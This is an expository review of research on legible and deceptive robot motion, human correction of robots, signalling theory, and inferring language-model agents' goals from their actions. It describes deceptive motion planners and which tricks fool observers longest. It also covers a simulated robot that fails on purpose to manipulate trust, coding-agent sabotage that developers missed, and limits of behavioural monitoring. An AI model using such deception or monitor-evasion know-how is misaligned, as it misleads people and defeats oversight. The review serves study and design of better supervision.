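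Faria and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in simulated teams of two. The leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its tasks, and the follower inferred the next task from the leader's actions with Bayes' rule. They compared a leader trained to maximize task reward with one trained to maximize the legible reward. The follower always acted to maximize task reward.

In the first experiment, the team had to collect six food items, each of which required both agents. The researchers ran 250 simulations for each kind of leader on seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20 cells. With a legible leader, teams finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the grids. On the other two, where teams took about 39 and 55 steps, the difference was about one step. Followers identified the next item half a step to a full step sooner on grids up to 8×8, and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger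 ones. The paper describes this improvement as significant on every grid, but the p-value for the smallest grid is 0.08.

In the second experiment, two hunters had to surround seven prey that moved away from them:

| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, efficient leader | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Did the follower identify the next prey sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | about 113 | about 90 | Yes |
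| 15×15 | about 135 | about 135 | Yes |
| 20×20 | about 315 | about 315 | No |

On the middle grid, the follower understood the leader sooner, but the team finished no faster, presumably because the leader's detours took up the time saved through better coordination. Food stays in place while the leader takes a clearer route, but prey can use the delay to escape or cluster together, and a larger grid gives them more room to do so. Faria and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it separately. They suggest that a leader could signal while the prey are spread out, then pursue them directly when clusters begin to form.

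## Does legible motion help a supervisor correct a robot?

A follower who infers a leader's goal assumes that the leader has chosen the right one. In most experiments with legible motion, the robot did have the right goal, and people only had to infer it so that they could do their own part. A supervisor, by contrast, already knows which goal the robot should have and watches to see whether it has that goal. If it doesn't, the supervisor needs to notice while there is still time to step in.

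In theory, legible motion also helps a supervisor correct a robot. Suppose a supervisor wants the left bottle in the earlier example, but the robot is reaching for the right one. The supervisor will stop the arm once they are 75% sure of the mistake. On the straight reach, the observer model gets to 75% when the hand has covered 79% of its path and has 0.9 units left to travel. On the outward swing, the model gets to 75% just before the turning point, when the hand has 2.1 units left.

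This calculation assumes that the supervisor initially considers both bottles equally likely. If the robot has usually been right, the supervisor might give the wrong bottle a prior probability of only 0.1. The posterior probability of the wrong bottle is then 0.15 halfway along the straight reach and 0.26 at the turning point of the swing. The model therefore predicts that people will correct a competent robot later and miss more of its mistakes.

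### An experiment with a robot that makes mistakes

The most direct test of these predictions is *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put a colored shape into the hole of the same color. They could grab and guide the arm at any time. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed preplanned paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

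A competent robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials, and an error-prone one in 25%. Half of the errors led to a hole of the wrong color, and the other half missed the holes and ended near the right one. The motion was predictable, legible or illegible. Illegible motion first headed toward holes the robot did not plan to use. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations of competence and motion type.

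The researchers expected people to correct legible motion earlier and to judge more accurately whether it needed correcting. They found no evidence for either effect. These are the averages for the first correction in a trial:

| Robot and motion | Time until correction | Share of path left |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, predictable | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Competent, legible | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Error-prone, predictable | 14.3 s | 4.6% |
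| Error-prone, legible | 14.8 s | 4.4% |

Legibility also had no significant effect on how many errors people missed or how many needless corrections they made. Legible motion may even have led to more needless corrections. People corrected the competent robot 211 times when its motion was legible, although it was meant to fail only 160 times, so at least 51 of those corrections were needless. With predictable motion they corrected it 175 times, so at least 15 were needless. In groups of ten, a few eager participants could produce this difference, but it could also mean that some people mistook an exaggerated path for an error.

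Legibility did affect one result. With the error-prone robot, the physical effort people put into a correction correlated with the correction's precision at 0.18 when the motion was predictable, but only at 0.01 when it was legible. The researchers therefore suggest predictable motion for a robot that often fails, if its designer wants people to correct it with more effort and precision. Even the higher correlation is weak, so it gives little support to a design rule.

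Legible motion may not have prompted earlier responses because it provides its information early and these participants acted late, letting the error-prone robot cover more than 95% of its path. Waiting did little harm, because the robot carried the shape most of the way and they could redirect it at the end. An error that ends beside the right hole also looks much like a success until the last moment, however much the robot exaggerates its motion. Legible motion might help more when a late correction is useless, as when a robot is about to pour something into the wrong container.

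Supervisors may also react to signs of trouble instead of inferring goals. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people explained why they had taken over from an exploring robot. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Others gave it a certain amount of time to solve the problem, or stepped in when they saw a wall or dead end. Such signs can come late, and they can also be ambiguous. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, yielding, replanning or failing.

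### Does past competence make people correct less?

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* reports that, in the shape experiment, people corrected a competent robot significantly earlier than an error-prone one when the motion was legible and predictable. They also missed fewer of the competent robot's errors, 2.8% compared with 11.3%. The researchers had predicted the opposite on both measures, as the observer model does. People also made needless corrections in 9.8% of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the error-prone robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

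The rates of missed errors do not fit the paper's counts. The error-prone robot was meant to fail in 1,440 trials and succeed in 480. The published rates imply about 1,290 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. Swapping the two groups' rates of missed errors raises the expected number to about 1,410. For the competent robot, the swap lowers the expected number from about 610 to 570, closer to the reported 539. The paper also gives the share of uncorrected trials that were errors, and those figures fit only if their labels are swapped too.

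A labeling mistake is the simplest explanation, though only the raw data could confirm it. If that explanation is correct, people missed 11.3% of the competent robot's errors and 2.8% of the other robot's, as the researchers originally predicted.

The timing result does not depend on these rates, but its averages include needless corrections, which would make up about a quarter of the corrections for the competent robot and less than 1% for the other. If people tend to make needless corrections early, those corrections would lower the competent robot's average. The analysis also treats 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

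In another experiment, a robot's past success made people step in less. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reached for an object, the participant could let it continue or take the object away. One version of the robot started with the glass, while another moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until last.

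People took the glass from the second robot 31% less often in an online study with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a laboratory study with 20. They were generally less likely to intervene when they reported more trust, especially with the glass. The results show that success reduces intervention. But the robot never failed in these studies, so every intervention was unnecessary, and the results don't show that success makes people miss errors.

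Chen and colleagues explored that danger in a simulation based on their participants' behavior, with a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. The robot's best plan was to reach for the can first and see whether the person intervened. If the person did not, the robot deliberately failed to pick up the bottles so that the person would trust it less and take over the glass.

Research on other automated systems also supports the original prediction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as monitoring a system too little and performing badly as a result. It cites findings that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, and that people detected more failures when reliability was lower. On balance, the evidence suggests that a system's past competence makes people correct it less, with the shape experiment as a doubtful exception.

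### What the moment of a correction reveals

A correction also gives the robot information about what the person wants. Most methods for learning from corrections use only the new path, but when the person steps in is evidence too. Suppose a robot moves toward the red hole and then turns toward the blue one. Someone who wants the shape in the red hole has little reason to intervene before the turn, while someone who wants it in a yellow hole on the other side of the board would probably have intervened sooner.

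Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. If all goals are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives:

P(goal | time of correction, robot's path) ∝ P(time of correction | goal, robot's path)

To estimate the right-hand side, they trained a neural network on corrections by 120 people doing the same shape task. For each moment of the robot's path, the network received seven features:

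- how closely the robot's direction matched that of a smooth, natural path to the goal
- how far its position was from that path
- how directly it was heading for the goal
- how steady its direction was
- its distance from the goal
- how the efficiency of its route was changing
- Dragan's legibility score for the motion so far

The network calculates the legibility score for the hole where the shape belongs, even if the robot is heading for a different one. If the robot moves legibly toward the wrong hole, the score is low. The score measures how much the robot seems to be heading for the correct hole, which is different from the legible motion that the earlier experiment tested.

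The seven features together predicted corrections better than efficiency alone. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, predictions got worse without efficiency, directness, steadiness or the match with a natural direction, depending on how late the corrections were. They do not list legibility among the features whose removal hurt, but it may still matter, because the features overlap and the network could recover much of the same information from the others. Removing the distance from the goal improved most predictions, which suggests that people pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it has to go.

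Wang and colleagues next combined timing with where the person grasped the robot and the direction of their first push. For corrections made within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path, the combination located the intended goal significantly better than timing alone or the grasp and push alone, so the robot could start helping before the person finished the correction. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, adding timing to the grasp and push made the estimate worse. Timing also added nothing once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

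Most corrections in one data set came too late to benefit from legible motion. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found only 876 of its approximately 3,585 corrections in the first 90% of the path. About three quarters therefore seem to have come in the last tenth.

The 2026 preference study used those 876 earlier corrections to estimate how much people valued the robot's behavior at each moment. It turned each correction into a set of comparisons. It ranked each moment before the intervention slightly below the previous one, on the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot declined until they stepped in. For the period after the intervention, it ranked each part of the corrected path above the corresponding part of the path the robot had planned.

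The comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the goal, while those from before it were best for forecasting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A model that used both did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data. The forecasting task was easier than real prediction because the model was given the correct goal and only trials in which a correction occurred, so it did not have to predict whether the person would intervene.

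Legibility is again only one of the seven input features in this work, and Wang and Fitzgerald did not test what it contributes or compare legible with predictable motion. The two 2026 studies show that robots can learn from when people intervene, but not that legible motion makes people intervene sooner or more accurately.

### Noticing a mistake or agreeing sooner?

In the earlier experiments where legible motion helped people, the robot was usually right. In the tea-order study, for example, HERB did not bring the wrong cup, so participants who responded faster were agreeing with the robot faster. The joystick experiments by Liu and colleagues come closer to supervision, because users had to judge whether the robot had understood them. But the researchers counted "yes" as the correct answer, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly without looking at the robot's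 motion.

Legible motion also cut joystick input by 47% in the simulation, because people let go of the joystick once they believed the robot had understood. That saves effort when the robot is right, but Liu and colleagues did not test a robot that was confidently wrong.

A proper test would have the robot pursue a wrong goal in some trials and would make late corrections useless. It would also count the errors people catch separately from their needless corrections, because an odd-looking motion could make people suspicious of everything the robot does. They would then catch more errors without being any better at telling a wrong goal from a right one.

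A clear signal helps only if the supervisor checks it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose vehicles for 120 missions with advice from a program that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Some participants also saw details of how the program had calculated its scores. These details made decisions faster and more accurate, and people no longer rejected good advice more often when it came from the less reliable program. But they still accepted bad advice more often from the more reliable program, possibly because they were checking it less.

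Understanding a system may lead people to check it less. *Understanding Is Key* studied signalers working with a real automated system. Those who understood the automation better and had more faith in it were more willing to leave it unmonitored, and they intervened less often. Signalers who intervened rarely and those who intervened often differed more in how well they understood the system than in how reliable or competent they thought it was. This is a correlation, and the signalers who intervened rarely may have been right to leave the system alone. If legible motion has a similar effect, people may watch a robot less as they come to understand it, and could miss early signs of a mistake.

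## Can readable behavior be used to mislead?

A planner that can calculate which goal an observer will infer from a robot's motion can use that ability to mislead the observer as well as to make the goal clear. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) defines deceptive motion as motion that tricks the observer into believing that the robot is not moving toward its actual goal. Its planner uses the same observer model as legible motion, but lowers the posterior probability of the actual goal instead of raising it.

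Suppose the hand in the two-bottle example is reaching for the right bottle but first swings left, to (−1.5, 2). At the turning point, the observer gives the left bottle a probability of 0.76, the same as the right bottle got when the hand swung right. Because the hand has to come back across the table, the deceptive path is 38% longer than the straight one, compared with 11% for the swing to the right. Dragan and colleagues note that with two goals, the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy deception takes.

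### Does deceptive motion fool people?

Dragan and colleagues ran seven studies. In the first, six novices and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a dot with two or three possible goals. In about two thirds of the two-goal cases, the novices exaggerated the motion toward the wrong goal. Less often, they switched back and forth between the goals or kept the motion ambiguous for as long as possible. The planner could produce a version of each strategy.

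The next two studies tested such paths on 547 people online, who watched part of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. Paths from the planner, the animator and a novice all misled people significantly more than a straight line did. The novice's path, which hovered around the wrong goal before leaving it, kept people fooled the longest. Exaggeration misled more people than ambiguity, and ambiguity more than switching, partly because exaggeration makes observers confident of the wrong answer rather than unsure. But many people who watched the ambiguous path were sure the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle.

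The planner's deceptive motion also worked with a real robot arm, which another 120 people watched on video. Some said the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. Their reasoning follows the principle of rational action, which the planner relies on to mislead viewers. When the arm turned toward its actual goal, some viewers thought it was adjusting the hand's angle. In the fifth study, six people tried to deceive with their own arms, and three moved much as the robot did.

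*Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) replicated the basic effect with a different planner in two online studies, with 320 and 240 people, using mazes with obstacles. In the first study, the new planner's paths caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as paths from the 2015 method. That method searches only for small improvements and can get stuck near obstacles.

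In the same work, deception depends on the observer expecting the agent to move efficiently. In simulation, when the observer expected the agent to move almost at random, the planner defaulted to the shortest path, because no movement could change the observer's beliefs. Such an observer couldn't learn anything from legible motion either, since legible motion relies on the same expectation of efficiency.

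### Do people notice, and do they mind?

In the sixth study by Dragan and colleagues, 12 people played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterward, seven people thought the deception was intentional and five did not. Two of those five thought a programmer had scripted the motion, and the other three thought the arm had to move that way, for example to stretch out.

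Ratings of trust fell significantly after the deceptive round, and ratings of the robot as an adversary rose. One person who recognized the deception trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less even though it had played fairly, because they now knew it could trick them. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The paper's discussion lists this among the significant effects, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Engagement also rose, but the increase was no longer significant after a correction for testing several outcomes.

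This study was very small, and no comparison group played a third round against a predictable robot. The researchers also asked people, apparently before the final ratings, whether the motion had seemed aimed at the other bottle and whether that was intentional. These questions could have made people more suspicious.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) studied deception outside a competitive game. Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by offering a cone and pulling it away several times before handing it over. The researchers had a robot arm do the same with a toy cone on the end of a rod. They analyzed responses from 90 people who had experienced both the teasing and a straightforward handover, and who had not been told to expect any tricks.

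People found the teasing handover more enjoyable, engaging and challenging, and rated the robot somewhat more competent. But they rated it less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe and less competent themselves. Ratings did not differ significantly between people given short, medium and long versions of the routine. People who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who did not.

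The teasing robot swung a rod near people's hands, so the motion may account for some of the fall in perceived safety. Testing a robot that moved just as much but announced the game in advance would help separate the effect of the motion from that of the trick. Each participant experienced the trick only once, so the study cannot show whether the fun or the distrust would last longer. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found similarly mixed effects, from lower trust to greater engagement and better performance.

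### Why a trick stops working

The last of the seven studies tested repeated deception. Fifty-one people watched a dot move in six scenes, guessed its goal halfway through each one and then saw where it went. One version of the dot always exaggerated its motion toward the wrong goal, and another always stayed ambiguous. In the first scene, the exaggerated path fooled everyone, while the ambiguous one fooled about 40%. By the sixth, the exaggerated path fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous one.

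With two possible goals, a robot that always points to the wrong one is as informative as a robot that always points to the right one, provided the observer knows which it does. If the goals are equally likely beforehand and the observer knows that the robot points to the wrong one with probability *q*, the posterior probability of the goal it points to is 1 − *q*. The robot conveys the least when it points to the wrong goal half the time.

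A third version of the dot used this idea by moving deceptively in the first scene and then choosing at random between deceptive and legible motion. It fooled people more often than either of the other versions because many of them kept trusting its motion after it had sometimes been legible. However, the random choices happened to make its motion deceptive in four of the six scenes, so someone who always trusted it would have been wrong 67% of the time. Some of its advantage over the ambiguous dot, which fooled people about half the time, may be due to chance.

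A robot also can't keep up a deception until it arrives. According to the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a deception can last only until the robot comes within the radius where its actual goal must be the most probable one, as with Masters and Sardina's airport gates. For the two bottles, which stand 2 units apart, the radius is 1 unit. A deadline can end the deception sooner. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an agent on a simulated drive through Manhattan made a misleading detour when it had to arrive within 40 minutes, but took the shortest route when the limit was 30 minutes.

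### When some observers should understand and others should not

A football player may want to deceive an opponent while letting a teammate know where the ball will go. Yammanuru and colleagues modeled this problem mathematically with the positive and negative observer weights described earlier. Their *illegibility score* is the average of 1 minus the posterior probability of the actual goal, weighted toward early moments in the same way as the legibility score, so the two scores add up to 1 for any path and observer.

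Under this definition, the robot can inform a friend without informing an opponent only if the two differ in what they see or know. If they see the same things, reason in the same way and have weights of 1 and −1, the planner tries to maximize the friend's legibility score plus the opponent's illegibility score, but this total is 1 for every path.

Two of the simulated scenes illustrate this. The friend's weight was 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and the opponent's was −1 in both.

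| Scene | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Views partly overlap | Toward a decoy goal | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Views partly overlap | Avoiding the opponent's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend sees everything the opponent sees | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Friend sees everything the opponent sees | Toward a decoy goal | 0.369 | 0.368 |

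In the first scene, the robot could signal in a place where only the friend was looking. In the second, when the robot misled the opponent, it misled the friend about as much.

Yammanuru and colleagues tested their planner only on mathematical models of observers, not people. The observers stood still, and the planner knew what each one could see and whose side it was on. The researchers acknowledge that a real opponent might learn to recognize a repeated deception.

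Illegibility is defined as one minus legibility, so it doesn't separate confusion from deception. If an observer thinks three goals are equally likely, illegibility is 0.67, even though the observer believes nothing false. The researchers therefore also report separate scores for how strongly a path suggests a decoy and how equally likely it makes the goals seem.

Observers can differ in what they know rather than in what they see. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treated making a goal legible as the exact opposite of hiding it, and considered one kind of observer at a time. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) combined the two in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*. In their example, factories A and B each have two packages, and a truck will deliver two of the four. A friendly observer has a barcode database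 that shows which factory each loaded package came from. If the truck loads both packages from A, the friend knows which two it is delivering, while an opponent without the database must still consider six possible pairs. The method works only if the planner knows how the observers' information differs, and the researchers tested it on standard planning problems, not on people.

### Which signals are hard to fake?

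If a robot might be trying to mislead, an observer has to ask who else would make the same movement. Bayes' rule gives the answer for two goals:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × P(signal | goal A) / P(signal | goal B)

A signal for goal A is informative only to the extent that an agent with goal B would be less likely to send it. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be reaching for the left or the right bottle, and robots reaching for the right one always swing to the right. If robots reaching for the left bottle never do, an observer who sees the swing can be certain that the goal is the right bottle. If 10% of them do, the probability is 0.91, and if 50% do, it is 0.67. If all of them do, it is 0.5, the same as before the observer saw the swing.

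Political scientists study the same problem in threats between states. Slantchev (2004) explains in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that if a statement could convince an opponent that a leader was willing to fight, unwilling leaders would make it too, so the opponent would have no reason to believe it. A robot's spoken "I'm reaching for the right bottle" has this weakness, and so does a signal light. Both work well in cooperative settings because the robot has no reason to lie.

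In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that honest signals can be free or even profitable to send, provided that a would-be cheat faces a worse trade-off between the cost of the signal and the benefit of being believed. This contradicts the common view that honest signals must be costly.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with 196 students that varied the two kinds of cost separately. Each sender had a hidden type, high or low, and chose one of two signals. Receivers then decided whether to give the sender money, and they profited from giving only if the sender was the high type. When the extra cost of the stronger signal was greater for low types than for high types, 71% of signals were honest. The share was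 56% when the extra cost was the same for both types and 49% when there was no extra cost. Whether high types paid for the stronger signal, sent it free or earned money from it made no significant difference. Receivers gained less than the share of honest signals would suggest, because even in the best condition they made the right decision only 58% of the time.

The outward swing is a signal of this kind. It adds 0.44 units to the path of a robot reaching for the right-hand bottle, and 1.58 units to the path of a robot that swings the same way but takes the left-hand one. If being believed is worth one unit of travel, only the first robot has a reason to swing. If it is worth two, both do, and an observer can no longer use the swing to tell them apart. The observer model includes path length but not the benefit of being believed, so it doesn't cover the second case.

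Early motion is the easiest to fake because doing so adds the least distance. A robot that heads straight for the left of two bottles and then turns toward the one on the right travels only 4% farther than necessary if it turns a quarter of the way along, but 24% farther if it turns after three quarters. Legibility scores give the most weight to early motion, but it is the least trustworthy evidence when the robot has a reason to deceive.

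An action is stronger evidence of one goal if it makes the other goal harder to reach. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes between *sinking costs*, or giving something up at the start whatever happens later, and *tying hands*, or doing something that will hurt the leader only if they back down. Slantchev argues that mobilizing an army does both, since it is expensive and improves the chances of winning a war.

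Circling the table before reaching would only use up time and energy, without favoring either bottle. The outward swing commits the robot slightly to the right bottle, since it leaves the left one farther away. Closing the gripper around the right bottle commits the robot much more, because it must put that bottle down before it can pick up the other. If the robot is honest but mistaken, committing actions like these also make it harder for a person to redirect it.

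### Measuring accidental deception

Dragan and colleagues defend developing these models, even though they can be used to mislead people, because a robot that can generate deceptive motion can also measure how deceptive its ordinary motion is and so avoid deceiving people by accident. Before the robot moves, the planner can calculate the posterior probability of every candidate goal at each moment of the path. If a wrong goal is the most probable one for part of the path, the planner can choose a different path or add a spoken message.

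Accidental deception is a practical problem. In the tea-order study, HERB's functional motion made some participants suspect a trick. In the joystick simulation by Liu and colleagues, ordinary assistance often failed to show people which goal the robot had inferred.

The check should cover the posterior throughout the motion, since an average can hide a misleading stretch. A path that keeps the observer's probability for the true goal at 0.5 throughout can have the same legibility score as one that first convinces them of the wrong goal and then corrects them. Any error in the observer model, such as a goal missing from the robot's list, also affects the check.

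Designers can also change the surroundings instead of the motion. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) uses *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take without revealing its goal. In the earlier grid, with goals in the two top corners, an efficient robot can go up three times before it has to turn. Blocking the cell in front of the robot's starting point forces it to step left or right at once, which reduces worst-case distinctiveness from three to zero. A designer who wants to keep the robot's goal private can instead rearrange the space to make the possible goals harder to tell apart.

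The count depends on how the agent behaves. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends it to agents that don't take the best route, such as people who overvalue immediate rewards. An agent willing to make a detour to deceive could still step left first and then go to the right-hand corner.

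## Can an AI agent's purpose be read from its actions?

A language-model agent works on a task one action at a time. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, proposes a *tool call*, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model selects the next step. The record of these calls is the agent's closest equivalent to a robot's trajectory. A supervisor reading it wants to know what the agent is trying to do, preferably before the agent finishes.

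Bayes' rule works for commands as well as movements, so the observer model still applies in principle, but its inputs are much harder to specify for software.

### How a software agent differs from a reaching arm

The possible goals are easy to list when a robot is choosing between two bottles on a table. Nobody can write a complete list for an agent that has access to a company's files and is told to "clean up this project", and its supervisor may not think of the purpose that matters. Research on goal inference often avoids this problem by giving the observer a list. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the observer is a language model that chooses among listed goals. After an agent had picked up block A, stacked it on block S and put block C on top, the model correctly chose the goal with those blocks in that order. In another case, it had seen only one action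 and rated all the goals equally likely.

The observer also needs to know what efficient behavior looks like. People who had reached for objects all their lives still disagreed about how HERB would do it. Far fewer people know the shortest way to move a database, and an agent can often make the same change with one command or with twenty. Single commands can be ambiguous too. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make a failing software test pass and switches off one line of the test file. The agent may be experimenting to find the fault or disabling a check that it cannot satisfy.

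The number of actions can also make an agent's purpose hard to read. In experiments by Bobadilla and colleagues with two coding agents, the median run had 8 tool calls for one agent and 16 for the other, but the longest run had 144. About 70% of all calls only read files or ran checks, so a supervisor would have to find the revealing steps among many routine ones. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of software developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

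A hand reaching for one of two bottles can grasp only one, so evidence against the left bottle is evidence for the right one. A software agent, however, can serve several purposes at once. If a supervisor considers ten purposes and each may be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations. Clear evidence that the agent is doing its assigned task may therefore not show whether it is also doing something else.

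Software is easier to observe than a robot in one respect. A log can record every call exactly, nothing blocks the view, and a reviewer can reread it.

### How well can observers infer ordinary purposes?

When an agent simply does what a user asked, its tool calls often reveal the request. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models reconstruct users' requests from the calls and their results. Other language models judged that the best reconstructions matched the original request about 85% of the time. For example, if an agent looks up normal blood pressure values and then asks for low-salt recipes, the user probably has high blood pressure.

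This readability is a privacy risk, because outside companies run many of the tools that agents use and could learn things about users that the users never told them. The result is also weak evidence about hidden purposes, because these agents had none. The observers saw complete sequences of calls, and a tool's name and description often come close to stating the purpose.

Accuracy can be much lower when the observer has to decide early. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four systems that infer agents' goals from their paths. The best one identified the right goal 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of the path, 36% of the time halfway and 56% at the end. The figures were nearly the same for agents it had not encountered in training. A supervisor who wants to step in before the agent finishes has to rely on the less accurate early guesses, which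 legible behavior is meant to improve.

### Thirty-six invented characters

An agent's immediate aim may be easier to infer than the values that govern how it pursues that aim. Starace and Soule (2026) tested the two separately in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. They had one small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon game. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". These came from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, in which a character is good, neutral or evil and also lawful, neutral or chaotic.

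In the final version of the experiment, the agent crossed a grid of 100 rooms. Some contained objects that tested its motivation, such as a heavy golden idol that a character seeking wealth should take and a character in a hurry should leave. Others contained moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept a corrupt officer's offer of power over other travelers. The games produced more than 1.5 million behavioral sequences, and about 1.2 million remained after filtering. Starace and Soule then trained neural networks to identify the character from its behavior.

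The networks identified the motivation with 98 to 100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, but identified the belief system at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy varied by belief system, from 23% for lawful neutral characters to 59% for chaotic evil ones. Starace and Soule explain that betrayal and theft fit few value systems, while a character might help a stranger out of kindness, out of duty or in the hope of a favor. An older type of network improved only from 19% to 23% when the researchers raised the share of rooms that tested values from 30% to 81% and also recorded the agent's questions.

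The artificial setting affects both results. The model was playing roles from a prompt, not acting on values acquired in training. The researchers made the four motivations easier to infer by designing objects to bring them out and by keeping only games in which the agent's choices fitted its character well. The networks also received the agent's questions, such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?", so they were not relying on its actions alone. The questions cannot explain the whole result, though, because accuracy for motivations was just as high in earlier versions without them.

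The low 34% ceiling for belief systems may partly come from the role-playing or the scoring. In one published example, a "chaotic evil" character reports a warden's abuse to the authorities, and the scoring system rates this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character. If the labels describe the behavior this loosely, better labels might have been easier to infer.

The networks' accuracy also fell when other language models played the same characters, to about 60% for motivations and between 11% and 22% for belief systems. The researchers did not retrain the networks, so the other models may be just as readable to an observer trained on their behavior. But a monitor trained on one model may fail without warning when a company switches to another.

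The gap between motivations and values is therefore more credible than either number. Theory also predicts this gap. Starace and Soule cite a proof from 2000 that infinitely many sets of preferences can produce the same best behavior. A supervisor may easily see that an agent is trying to save storage space but be unable to tell whether it would follow a record-keeping rule that got in the way.

### The same behavior from different beliefs

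Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions under assumptions that favor the observer. It assumes that the agent always chooses what it believes is best, that its beliefs about the results of its decisions are correct in a familiar setting, and that the observer can see those results. But the observer doesn't know the agent's *world model*, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

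In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A restores the health of 40% of patients, and treatment B restores the health of 60%. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients naturally have a certain level. The AI must then treat new patients who take a second drug that brings them all to that level. Two world models fit the earlier observations equally well. In the first, A would help 20% of the new patients and B would help 80%. In the second, A would help 80% and B would help 40%. The AI will choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, but an observer can't tell from its past behavior which one it has.

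The observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than the worst case for some alternative. Suppose B has helped 80% of the patients who naturally had the new blood pressure level, and A has helped 30% of them. If 90% of all patients had that level, B must help at least 72% of people in the new setting (0.9 × 0.8). A can help at most 37% (0.9 × 0.3, plus the remaining 10%), so the AI will not choose A. If only 40% of patients had that level, B might help as few as 32% and A as many as 72%, so the observer can't rule out either.

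Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible behavior, as does knowing which factors influence which others. But if the agent learns that something has changed and neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The same is true if the agent is pursuing a substitute for its official goal and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

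An agent's purpose is hard to infer from an action because the action depends on both the agent's goal and its beliefs. An agent may delete a log because it wants to hide something or because it wrongly believes that a backup exists. The command is the same in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only if something else the agent does, such as checking for the backup, reveals what it believes.

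### When actions do not follow from a goal

Goal inference also assumes that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model, in mazes shown to it in full as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward the key. An observer who assumed the agent was efficient would take such a move as evidence that the key was its goal. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

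Other inefficient moves may have come from a mistaken picture of the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct that picture from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the agent, the walls and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were inefficient in the real maze were efficient in the reconstructed one. This is modest evidence, since a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by luck. Across all moves, the agent's behavior matched the reconstructed maze about 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the real maze.

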